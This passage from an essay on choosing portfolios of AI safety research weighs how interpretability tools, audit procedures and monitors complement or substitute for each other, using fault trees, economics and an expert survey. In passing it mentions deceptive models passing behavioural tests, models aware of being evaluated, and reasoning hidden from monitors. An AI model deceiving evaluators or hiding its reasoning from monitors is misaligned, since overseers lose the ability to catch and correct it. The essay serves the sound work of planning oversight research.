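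To avoid this error, the analyst has to list every basic event that the work would change and then change them together. Adding up the separate cuts would give 0.0168, which slightly overstates the total because the audit and the monitor are substitutes. A shared tool can also make failures coincide. If the monitor improved only when the tool worked, and still failed 40 percent of the time overall, the cut would be 0.015.

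### Distance

Foundational work may not change the probability of any basic event until later research uses it. For example, a theory of how models represent their goals could allow a later project to lower a tool's failure probability to 0.2 instead of only to 0.6.

| What follows the theory | Risk without the theory | Risk with the theory | Value of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further projects | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0 |
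| Procedure project only | 0.0455 | 0.0455 | 0 |
| Tool project only | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| Tool and procedure projects | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

Joint importance can't correct this error, because the theory doesn't correspond to any event in the fault tree. The analyst has to model how the theory would change a later project, and then how that project would change a basic event. If developers release dangerous models before anyone has built the tool, the theory does nothing to prevent that harm.

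### Why markets underfund basic research

A well-known economic explanation for the neglect of basic research concerns incentives more than measurement. *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (Nelson, 1959) argues that a firm funds research only as far as its own expected profits justify. Basic research often produces results that the firm can't patent or that are useful in industries where it sells nothing. The firm therefore captures only part of the benefit and spends less than would be best for society. Nelson expected firms with a wide range of products to fund more basic research, because they are more likely to have a use for an unexpected result.

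Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, also identified a problem with selling information. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Arrow thought basic research was especially unlikely to be fully rewarded, because it serves mainly as an input to other research.

On this account, a company that knew the exact social value of a project would still spend too little on it. An AI company, for example, might calculate a tool's joint value correctly and still underfund it because other companies would get most of the benefit. A charitable foundation can avoid that problem because it doesn't need to capture the benefits, but it would still choose badly if it scored each project separately.

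### Complementary tasks

Kremer (1993) comes closer to the measurement problem in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production in Kremer's model consists of n tasks, each done with a quality q between 0 and 1, and

expected output = A × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where A depends on the number of tasks and the amount of capital. One badly done task can ruin the product, and a larger quantity of mediocre work can't make up for it. The audit in the three-safeguard example is an O-ring process with two tasks, since it succeeds with probability (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂).

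Real audits have more links, from getting access to acting on the findings. If five links each hold half the time, the audit leads to action on a misaligned model 3 percent of the time. Raising one link to 90 percent brings the figure to 6 percent, while raising all five brings it to 59 percent. The gain from improving a link is proportional to the product of the rates at which the other links hold, so it is largest for the weakest link, but even that gain is small when several links are weak.

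Milgrom and Roberts (1990) gave a more general account of complementarity in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*. Two activities are complements if doing more of one raises the return on doing more of the other:

f(x′, y′) − f(x, y′) ≥ f(x′, y) − f(x, y) whenever x′ > x and y′ > y

The condition needs no derivatives, so it also covers all-or-nothing choices such as whether to fund a project. Milgrom and Roberts used it to explain why manufacturers adopted flexible machines, short production runs and small inventories together. Adopting one of these practices alone might not pay, even if adopting all of them would.

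Their theory also predicts that when one activity becomes cheaper, a firm should do more of that activity and its complements. If interpretability tools became cheaper, a planner would have reason to spend more on audit procedures.

### An expert survey of research areas

Funders comparing many kinds of research often have to rely on expert opinion. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, produced the most detailed ranking of this kind for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 technical research areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents first chose the broad categories they knew, then rated individual areas within them.

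Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about an area on a five-point scale. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each statement.

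| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 12 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of language-model reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
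| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 24 | Theoretical foundations for evaluation | 4.07 | 3.81 | 15.50 |
| 55 | Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 68 | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 | 3.33 | 8.89 |
| 76 | Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

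Experts rated evaluation and monitoring highly and most theory poorly. Applied interpretability ranked 13th, while the foundations of interpretability ranked 55th. Experts may have overlooked what foundational work makes possible, or they may have considered it and still expected little from the work, so a low score is not evidence of neglect.

The importance statement assumes that somebody implements the solutions, but it doesn't specify how far other areas will have advanced by then. In the three-safeguard example, a perfect tool would remove 18 percent of the risk if the procedure stayed as it is now, and 89 percent of the remaining risk if the procedure project had already succeeded. Two experts who agreed on every number in the model could therefore rate the tool very differently.

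The survey's respondents disagreed more about foundational work. The variance of their importance ratings was 2.95 for feature and circuit analysis and 2.55 for interpretability foundations, but only 0.55 for applying interpretability. This may be partly because they made different assumptions about other research. They may also just have disagreed about the quality of the work.

The ranking also omits "auditing mechanisms", the most obvious complement to interpretability, which was on the original list but which too few people rated. O'Brien and colleagues recommend talent programs and subsidized access to advanced models as "enablers", but respondents rated neither because the survey covered only technical research.

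O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year, $10 million test puts long-term work at a disadvantage. They separately list areas that scored much higher on importance than on tractability. One is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it has learned, even when its training doesn't reward doing so.

The survey is rough even as a ranking of separate areas, and O'Brien and colleagues call its results directional. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, which would have dropped to third if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5. The scores also measure agreement rather than the amount of risk reduced, so experts may strongly agree that two areas would each reduce risk significantly even if one would reduce it ten times as much as the other.

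A future survey could ask experts to rate an area twice, once assuming that research in another specified area succeeds and once assuming that it doesn't. The 76 ranked areas form 2,850 pairs, so the experts would first have to nominate the pairs that seem likely to interact.

### Which proposals need which kind of interpretability

"Interpretability" may be too broad to score as a single item. In a blog post, Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) argued that interpretability helps mainly by enabling other alignment proposals, and that researchers should choose what to work on based on what those proposals need.

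| Proposal | What somebody needs to know | Kind of interpretability that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Whether a newly trained model is still faithful to its overseer | Comparisons between successive models |
| Debate | Whether a debater is lying at a particular moment | Explanations of single actions |
| Recursive reward modelling, in which AIs help people judge stronger AIs | Whether the new AI's reasoning is sound, as well as its behavior | Comparisons of reward models, and tools that an AI helper can use |
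| Detecting mesa-optimizers, trained models that pursue goals of their own | Whether training has produced such a model, and how | A global view of the model and its training |

A method that compares two models might be easier to build than one that fully explains a single model. It could be enough for iterated amplification, because people would trust the first model and check only the changes. Debate needs explanations of individual actions, such as evidence about which training examples most influenced a debater. Most of the other proposals need a global view of a model's reasoning, which Kirk and colleagues expect to be harder to get but more likely to help.

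An interpretability project's value therefore depends on which proposal succeeds. Experts in a later survey by O'Brien and colleagues ranked debate 32nd, iterated amplification 47th and recursive reward modelling 63rd. A planner who shared their doubts would place little value on a tool that suited only one of the three.

Audits are a more dependable complement, since developers already run them. But Kirk and colleagues point out that if an audit finds misalignment, the developer's only next step may be to train another model and hope it is aligned. Suppose a company retrains until a model passes an audit that catches 72 percent of misaligned models and never rejects an aligned one. If one training run in ten produces a misaligned model, 3 percent of the models that pass will be misaligned. If eight runs in ten do, 53 percent will be, so this audit can't make up for a training method that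 usually fails.

Kirk and colleagues also warn that filtering could cause harm if the misaligned models that pass the filter are especially malicious. They advise against funding interpretability work that mainstream machine-learning researchers would do anyway, though in 2020 they saw little sign of this happening.

### Interpretability as one layer among several

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. Nanda agrees that a deceptive model could pass behavioral tests, but argues that interpretability has equally deep problems, because its best tools introduce errors and can miss things. On this view, developers should combine many imperfect defenses, including interpretability. It would be worth funding even if it didn't work on superintelligent systems,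 as long as it made the powerful systems that precede them safer.

*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but says that "failure to do so tells us little". Bayes' rule shows why a positive result can be so much more informative than a clean one. Suppose a tool detects 15 percent of misaligned models and never flags an aligned one, and that the prior probability of misalignment is 10 percent. A clean result lowers that probability only to 8.6 percent, but a positive result raises it to 100 percent. Almost all of the tool's value then depends on somebody acting on a positive result.

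Nanda's portfolio gives interpretability two roles. It is a substitute for better behavioral tests when it provides separate evidence, and a complement when it improves those tests, as it can by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. A planner who knows only that interpretability is "one layer" can't tell whether progress on evaluations makes interpretability more or less valuable.

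One reader replied to Nanda that about half of interpretability's value comes from clarifying the concepts that safety research depends on, rather than from detecting misalignment. This benefit does not directly change any basic event, so it is easy to miss and hard to check.

### Shorter horizons

Two leading interpretability teams have moved toward work with identifiable users. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team would instead choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well and where its skills give it an advantage, and would measure progress by experiment. Nanda's first example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* was Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where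 the user was the team running the tests.

The DeepMind team measures progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for a more distant goal and can be tested on today's models. This makes progress measurable, but the tasks may measure the wrong thing. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. The team recommends that researchers try to break their own proxies, but the review asks who would do this, when and how.

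Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. It had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science of how models think and generalize. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools of this kind already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

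Lindsey also argues that the need has become more urgent. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Monitors that read only the written reasoning and outputs may therefore catch less. Investigators also need to find out why models misbehaved in recent security incidents.

The point about monitors fits the three-safeguard example, where the audit and the monitor are substitutes. If the monitor's failure probability rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the tool and procedure projects together would cut risk by 0.056 instead of 0.035. Nanda has suggested that monitoring written reasoning probably offers easier gains than interpretability, but this becomes less certain if the reasoning becomes less informative.

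Having users in the same company solves much of the partner problem, since the people who build a tool can see whether monitors and investigators adopt it. The drawback is that work likely to produce results only after 18 months has to fit into whatever basic science the team keeps. Two major teams have also made a similar change, so good foundational projects may have lost their usual sponsors. That would give outside funders a reason to look at such projects, but not to assume that they are good. If the teams left because the work was too hard, more money might not achieve much.

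Recent work partly supports both sides. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, which came out of the older agenda, to suppress Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, but simple comparisons of prompts also worked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used language autoencoders in a real audit. Like the older tools, these reconstruct a model's activity, but they don't aim to break it into components.

Researchers still disagree about how far off a full understanding of neural networks is. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in a post that the networks' tangled structures may follow a logic that researchers have misread. Cammarata found that one neuron in an early image classifier detected a V shape common to cars and cats. Its response to both had looked like a sign of hopeless complexity. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026),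 Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the workings of top models. If Cammarata is right, the move to shorter horizons gives up more than the two teams expect.

### Checking a claim that research is enabling

Almost any project can be called enabling, because some later work could conceivably use it. Advocates of the tool project could cite its value if the procedure project has already succeeded (0.0315), and advocates of the procedure project could cite its value if the tool project has already succeeded (0.028). Each figure is correct on its own assumption, but their sum is 0.0595, more than the entire present risk of 0.049. A planner who accepted such claims would overvalue enabling work as badly as a one-at-a-time ranking undervalues it.

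A credible claim that research will enable other work needs a named user, a named parameter that the research would change, and a reason to think that the partner work will exist. The language autoencoders meet all three conditions, since their users are auditors, the parameter is the rate at which an audit finds a hidden objective, and the audits already take place. The claim "this will help us understand deep learning" has neither a named user nor a named parameter.

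It is often hardest to give a reason to expect that someone will do the partner work. If nobody has committed to the procedure project and it has only a one-in-ten chance of being completed, the tool project's expected value is about 0.0095, less than a third of the claimed 0.0315. A planner who can fund only one project should then choose the monitor. A funder who can pay for both the tool and the procedure doesn't have to guess whether someone else will complete the procedure, and can score the pair at 0.035.

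Some sound foundational work will fail this test because people may be unable to name who will use a result they can't predict. Part of Nelson's argument was that much of the value comes from unexpected uses. For such work, a funder has to rely on the record of how often the results of similar research were used and how long that took. The record has to include the projects that led nowhere, because researchers are much more likely to remember the abstract result that later became essential than the many that nobody used.

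## Choosing a portfolio of research directions

The best set of projects for a larger budget may leave out a project that was best for a smaller one. In the three-safeguard example, if every project costs the same, the best single project is the monitor, but the best pair is the tool and the procedure. Planners usually score the candidate projects, including the enabling ones, then rank them and fund from the top until the money runs out. This method can't make both of those choices, because under it a larger budget only adds projects.

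| Projects the budget covers | Best set | Cut from the best set | Cut if ranked by individual effect | Cut if ranked by total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor | 0.0245 | 0.0245 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Tool and procedure | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 3 | All three | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

Ranking the monitor first leads to the wrong choice when the budget covers two projects, and ranking any other project first leads to the wrong choice when it covers only one. No ranking of these projects can therefore be right at every budget, even with better data.

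This causes problems when funding arrives in instalments. Suppose R is the risk in each year, and a funder can pay for one project now and one more next year. Funding the monitor and then the tool cuts R by 0.0245 in the first year and by 0.028 in every later year. Funding the tool and then the procedure cuts R by only 0.007 in the first year but by 0.035 in every later year. Starting with the tool reduces risk by 0.0175 less in the first year and by 0.007 more in each later year, so it takes another two and a half years to make up the difference. The right order depends on how soon the funder expects dangerous models.

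### Picking the best next project

A planner can improve on a fixed ranking by using greedy selection: choose the project that reduces risk most, update the model as if that project had succeeded, then choose whichever project now adds most, and so on. This helps the planner avoid funding redundant projects. If the two highest-ranked projects were nearly identical monitors, a planner following a fixed ranking would fund both, but one using greedy selection would see that the second adds little.

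There is a well-known guarantee for this method when projects are substitutes. Let C be the cut in risk from a set of projects. C is submodular if a project never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it:

C(S and i) − C(S) ≥ C(T and i) − C(T) whenever T contains S but not i

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best set of the same size would achieve if C is submodular, no project increases risk, and all projects cost the same.

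To prove the guarantee, suppose the best set has k projects. Adding all of them to the current selection would close at least the whole gap in value between that selection and the best set. Because the projects are substitutes, their separate contributions add up to at least as much as their joint one, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. Greedy selection picks the project that adds the most, so it closes at least that share at every step. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best set's value, which is less than 1/e. For two projects, greedy selection therefore achieves at least 75 percent of the best set's value.

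It often does much better than that. Suppose each project multiplies the risk by its own fixed factor, as independent layers of defense on a single route to harm would. Then the best set of any given size consists of the projects with the smallest factors, and even ranking the projects individually is enough to identify it.

None of this holds for complements. In the example, greedy selection picks the monitor and then the tool, and by luck gets 80 percent of the best pair's risk reduction. Suppose instead that the tool and the procedure are both certain to fail at present, and that the monitor project would lower the monitor's failure probability only from 0.5 to 0.49. Greedy selection picks the monitor first, which cuts R by 0.001. The second grant then achieves nothing, while the tool and the procedure together would have cut R by 0.036. With a still weaker monitor project, greedy selection's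 share of the best pair's risk reduction can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Swapping can repair some of these mistakes. The planner takes the greedy selection and tries replacing each chosen project with each rejected one. In the original example, replacing the monitor with the procedure gives the best pair. Choosing five projects out of 20 leaves only 75 swaps to check. But if two projects are worthless without each other and the selection contains neither, single swaps can't find them, so the planner also has to try swapping in both at once.

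Unequal costs create a separate problem, even when projects don't interact. Planners often fund the project with the largest risk reduction per dollar first. With a budget of $2 million, they would fund a $100,000 project that cuts risk by 0.002 before a $2 million project that cuts it by 0.0245, and then they couldn't afford the larger one.

### The reactor airlock study

Engineers in industry often use a version of greedy selection based on importance measures. They find the event with the highest importance, choose an upgrade to address it, recalculate the importance measures, and repeat until they have spent the budget or the risk is acceptable. In *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) compared this procedure with a search over whole portfolios of upgrades.

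The test case was the airlock of a nuclear plant with a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design. The airlock keeps the pressure inside the reactor vault below the pressure outside to stop contaminants escaping. The top event is a failure to maintain that pressure boundary. The fault tree, which other researchers had drawn up for an accident in 2011, has nine basic events: failures of the pressure valve, doors, seals, gearbox, exhaust pipe and tank, an empty tank, and minor and major pipe leaks.

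Mancuso and colleagues turned the tree into a Bayesian network, in which a table of conditional probabilities replaces each gate. The table for an AND or OR gate contains only zeros and ones, but the network also allows intermediate values, dependent failures and events with more than two states. Pipe leakage, for example, becomes a single event that can be minor or major. The analysts then list the upgrades available for each event, with each upgrade's cost and its effect on the event's probability.

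Slides for the talk *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (2017) give the figures for the valve, with annualized costs:

| Upgrade to the valve | Cost | Multiplies failure probability by | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Calibration test | 30 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Sensor | 40 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Both | 60 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

If the test and the sensor did not interact, using both would multiply the failure probability by 0.001 and cost 70 units. Instead, using both multiplies it by 0.0001 and costs 60 units. The model therefore treats the combination as a third upgrade with its own cost and effect, and allows each portfolio at most one of the three.

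Mancuso and colleagues call this synergy, but the test and the sensor are complements only when risk reduction is measured proportionally. In absolute terms, the test alone lowers the valve's failure probability by 0.00009, the sensor alone by 0.000099, and both together by 0.00009999, little more than half the sum of the separate reductions. A planner who already had the sensor would have almost no reason to add the test.

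The coding itself is still useful for research planning. An analyst who doesn't know how a tool and a procedure combine could treat "audit fails" as one event and enter its probability with neither project, with each one alone, and with both. Projects that affect different events don't need this, because their interaction follows from the network's structure.

To find the best portfolios, the team uses implicit enumeration, a search that covers every possibility without examining each one. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios* (2019), a follow-up by the same team, sets out a version of the algorithm:

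1. Start with no upgrades.
2. Add upgrades one at a time in a fixed order, and record each affordable portfolio unless a recorded one is better. Delete any recorded portfolio that the new one beats.
3. If a portfolio breaks the budget or another constraint, and no further addition could fix that, stop extending it.
4. Remove the most recent addition, go on to the next upgrade in the order, and repeat until no portfolios are left to try.

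With the three alignment projects and money for two, the search tries the tool, then the tool and the procedure. All three cost too much, so it replaces the procedure with the monitor, then tries the remaining combinations in the same way. Skipping unaffordable portfolios saves much more work on longer lists. With 20 projects and money for three, only 1,351 of the roughly one million possible portfolios are affordable. The search abandons a portfolio only when it breaks a constraint, never because its projects look weak, so it can't miss a set of complements. The constraints can also exclude incompatible upgrades, require at least one project from a group, or cap the failure probability of a particular component.

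The comparison procedure ranked events by risk reduction worth, which is present risk divided by the risk if the event could never happen. Risk reduction worth gives the same order as FV. For the airlock, this ranking repeatedly left the analysts with unresolved questions. Valve failure came first, but two upgrades were available for it. Tank failure came next, and its only upgrade was so expensive that several cheap upgrades elsewhere might have reduced risk more. Later the valve came up again, and the analysts had to ask whether adding a second upgrade to it would work as well as installing both together.

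At different cost levels, the portfolio search left considerably less risk than selection by importance measures. A search that covers every affordable portfolio can't do worse in the model it searches, so the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. But the size depends partly on how the analysts answered those questions. The study is good evidence that importance measures can lead to poor portfolios, even in a system with nine basic events. It covers only one illustrative system, the airlock, so it doesn't show how often they do.

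### Projects that may fail

The best sets in the three-safeguard example assume that every project works. Suppose instead that each one succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and achieves nothing if it fails. Then a pair's interaction counts only if both succeed, which has probability s²:

expected cut from i and j = s × [C(i) + C(j)] + s² × [C(i, j) − C(i) − C(j)]

For the two leading pairs in the example this gives

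tool and procedure: 0.0105s + 0.0245s²

tool and monitor: 0.0315s − 0.0035s²

The tool and procedure are better if 0.0105 + 0.0245s > 0.0315 − 0.0035s, which simplifies to 0.028s > 0.021, or s > 0.75.

| Chance that each project succeeds | Tool and procedure | Tool and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0114 | 0.0149 |
| 0.75 | 0.0217 | 0.0217 |
| 0.9 | 0.0293 | 0.0255 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

A planner who expects half of all projects to fail should therefore follow the ordinary ranking and fund the tool and the monitor. Complementarity is a reason to fund a pair only when both projects are likely to work.

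Projects will differ in their chances of success. If the procedure and monitor projects are equally likely to succeed, the choice between them depends only on the tool's chance of success, which must still exceed 75 percent for the procedure to be the better choice. This chance matters because both pairs include the tool, and a working tool makes the procedure worth more and the monitor worth less. If the monitor project is certain to succeed and the other two are equally likely to succeed, the threshold rises to about 87 percent.

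Successes may also be correlated. One team might run both projects, or both might need access to the same company's models. If ρ is the correlation between two projects' successes, they both succeed with probability

s² + ρs(1 − s)

If every pair of projects has the same correlation, the tool and procedure are the better pair when

s + ρ(1 − s) > 0.75

The left side is the chance that one project succeeds given that another has. At a correlation of 0.25, the tool and procedure are better if s is above 0.67. A correlation of 0.5 lowers that threshold to 0.5, or to 0.56 if only the tool and procedure projects have correlated outcomes. If the projects compete for the same few engineers, so that one's success makes another's less likely, a correlation of −0.2 raises the threshold to 0.79.

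It helps if complementary projects succeed or fail together, because one success achieves little without the other. Substitutes are more useful when their outcomes are independent, so that one may work when the other doesn't. A funder might reasonably have one strong team develop both halves of an audit but have different teams develop two alternative monitors.

Waiting for results can be better than either fixed pair. Suppose the funder pays for the tool first. If it works, the funder pays for the procedure, and if it fails, for the monitor. The expected cut is

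s × (0.007 + 0.028s) + (1 − s) × 0.0245s = 0.0315s + 0.0035s²

This is more than either fixed pair achieves whenever s is below 1. At s = 0.75 it is 0.0256, compared with 0.0217 for each fixed pair. Starting with the procedure would give slightly less. Funding in sequence takes longer because the funder must learn whether the tool works before making the next grant. When there is little time, the funder has to commit to a pair at the start.

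### A workable procedure

A planner can start by writing down the chains of steps through which each project would help prevent a harm. The list shows which projects belong to the same chain, which ones protect against the same route to harm, and which steps nobody is working on.

Twenty projects form 190 pairs, far too many to ask experts about. The chains greatly reduce that number, because a strong interaction usually needs a mechanism, such as two links in one audit or two monitors that would miss the same behavior. If ten pairs have such a mechanism, the planner can estimate those ten interactions and provisionally treat the other pairs as additive.

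Experts also have to be able to answer the questions. In an early project report on the portfolio method, Compare expected trouble especially with conditional probabilities. Questions with many conditions are hard to answer, experts tire of long lists, and analysts need a way to check the answers for consistency. Experts may also give only rough verbal answers, for example that a barrier's chance of working well is "large".

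Interactions are the hardest thing for experts to estimate directly, so planners can calculate them from simpler estimates. A planner can ask an expert how many of 100 misaligned models an audit would catch today, with the better tool, with the better procedure, and with both, then calculate the interaction from the four answers, as in the two-by-two test. If an improvement lowers the count, the answers are inconsistent unless the expert can explain why. Experts who are unsure can give a range for each answer. For a chain with more than two weak links, the planner should also ask what would happen if every link improved.

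With these answers, the planner can calculate how much risk would remain under each portfolio within the budget. There are 15,504 ways to choose five projects out of 20, and a computer can check them all quickly if the model is simple.

The next step is to see whether the choice survives errors in the inputs. If all the projects succeed, the tool and procedure remain the best pair as long as

- the tool project lowers the tool's failure probability below 0.375 (the plan is 0.2)
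- the procedure project lowers the procedure's below 0.275 (the plan is 0.1)
- the monitor project leaves the monitor's above 0.167 (the plan is 0.25)

Each of these limits assumes that the other estimates are right. If the tool project reached only 0.3 and the procedure project only 0.2, both would be within their limits, but the tool and monitor would be the slightly better pair. Planners should therefore vary uncertain inputs together.

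Losoi (2013), in *Optimal Risk Reduction Portfolios in Fault Tree Analysis*, looked for the best ten of 31 components to duplicate in a system that removes leftover heat from a nuclear reactor. Losoi drew the components' failure probabilities at random from their ranges 4,000 times and found the best portfolio each time. The draws produced 97 different portfolios, and the most common one was best in only 18 percent of draws.

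The competing portfolios had a lot in common. Losoi calculated each component's core index, the fraction of these portfolios that include it. The index was about 1 for four components and about 0 for 13. A planner could safely duplicate the four, ignore the 13, and focus any further effort on the 14 in between.

In the alignment example, the tool is a similar core project. It belongs to the best pair whether projects are likely or unlikely to succeed, and also in the case above where two projects fall short of their targets. A planner who is sure of having money for two projects can therefore fund the tool now and choose between the procedure and the monitor later. If there were money for only one project, the tool would be a poor choice.

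Finally, the planner should look for missing partners. If another funder has already paid for a tool that works, the procedure project would cut R by 0.028 and the monitor project would cut it by 0.021. The procedure project is then the better grant, even though it ranks last by itself. If the tool isn't finished, the procedure project is better only if the tool has more than a 75 percent chance of success, the same threshold as before. If a partner is missing and a funder can't pay for both projects, the funder can make its grant for one conditional on somebody else funding the other.

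### Whether the estimates are good enough

Ranking projects separately doesn't avoid estimating their interactions, because it sets them all to zero. For two links in the same chain, most experts would make a better guess than zero. A skeptic could still object that nobody has reliable values for single projects, let alone for their interactions, and that multiplying guesses together only makes a weak analysis look precise. But the estimate doesn't have to be exact. If all the projects succeed, the tool and procedure are the best pair as long as their interaction is above 0.0175. The model's estimate is 0.0245, so the true value could be almost 30 percent lower without changing the choice.

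Even an error about the sign of the interaction may not change which pair of projects is best. If either a good tool or a good procedure were enough for a successful audit, the two projects would be substitutes, but funding both would still leave R at 0.001, compared with 0.00225 for the next best pair, the procedure and the monitor. A planner unsure whether the audit needs both parts or only one could therefore fund the tool and the procedure with some confidence. The distinction matters more to a planner with money for only one project, who should choose the procedure if either part is enough and the monitor if the audit needs both.

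The objection is stronger when a computer compares thousands of portfolios, because the search will favor those whose interactions have been overestimated. Suppose 190 pairs have no real interaction, and the estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.005. The largest estimate will be around 0.0135 on average, nearly twice the value of the tool project alone. With ten pairs, it would be around 0.008. This is a good reason to estimate only the pairs with a plausible mechanism, and to be suspicious of a portfolio that wins because of one large interaction.

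### When a plain ranking is enough

For choosing a single project, the individual effects are enough, provided the planner calculates them with everybody else's work in the model.

A ranking is also good enough when the changes are small (in the example, when each failure probability falls by less than about 0.014). A low chance of success has a similar effect, because it reduces the weight on a pair's interaction more than the weight on the two directions' individual effects.

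The remaining case is near-additive risks, which include many systems made of reliable parts and separate hazards that are each unlikely. If failures are rare enough for the rare-event approximation, and each project multiplies the probabilities it affects by a fixed factor, the calculated reduction in risk is submodular regardless of the fault tree's structure, so greedy selection keeps its guarantee.

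Losoi's cooling system shows how well a ranking can work under these conditions. When Losoi used single estimates for the probabilities and gave every component the same cost, the best order for duplicating components roughly followed their FV ranking. Duplicating one component lowered the system's failure probability to 47 percent of its original value, and duplicating six lowered it to 9 percent. Duplicating all 31 lowered it only to 7 percent, so mistakes in ordering the other 25 would have made very little difference.

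The audit in the three-safeguard example is at the other extreme, with parts that fail 80 and 90 percent of the time. If its tool and procedure each failed only 2 percent of the time, and two projects halved those failure rates, the interaction would account for half a percent of the audit's improvement. A planner could then rank the two projects separately and lose almost nothing.
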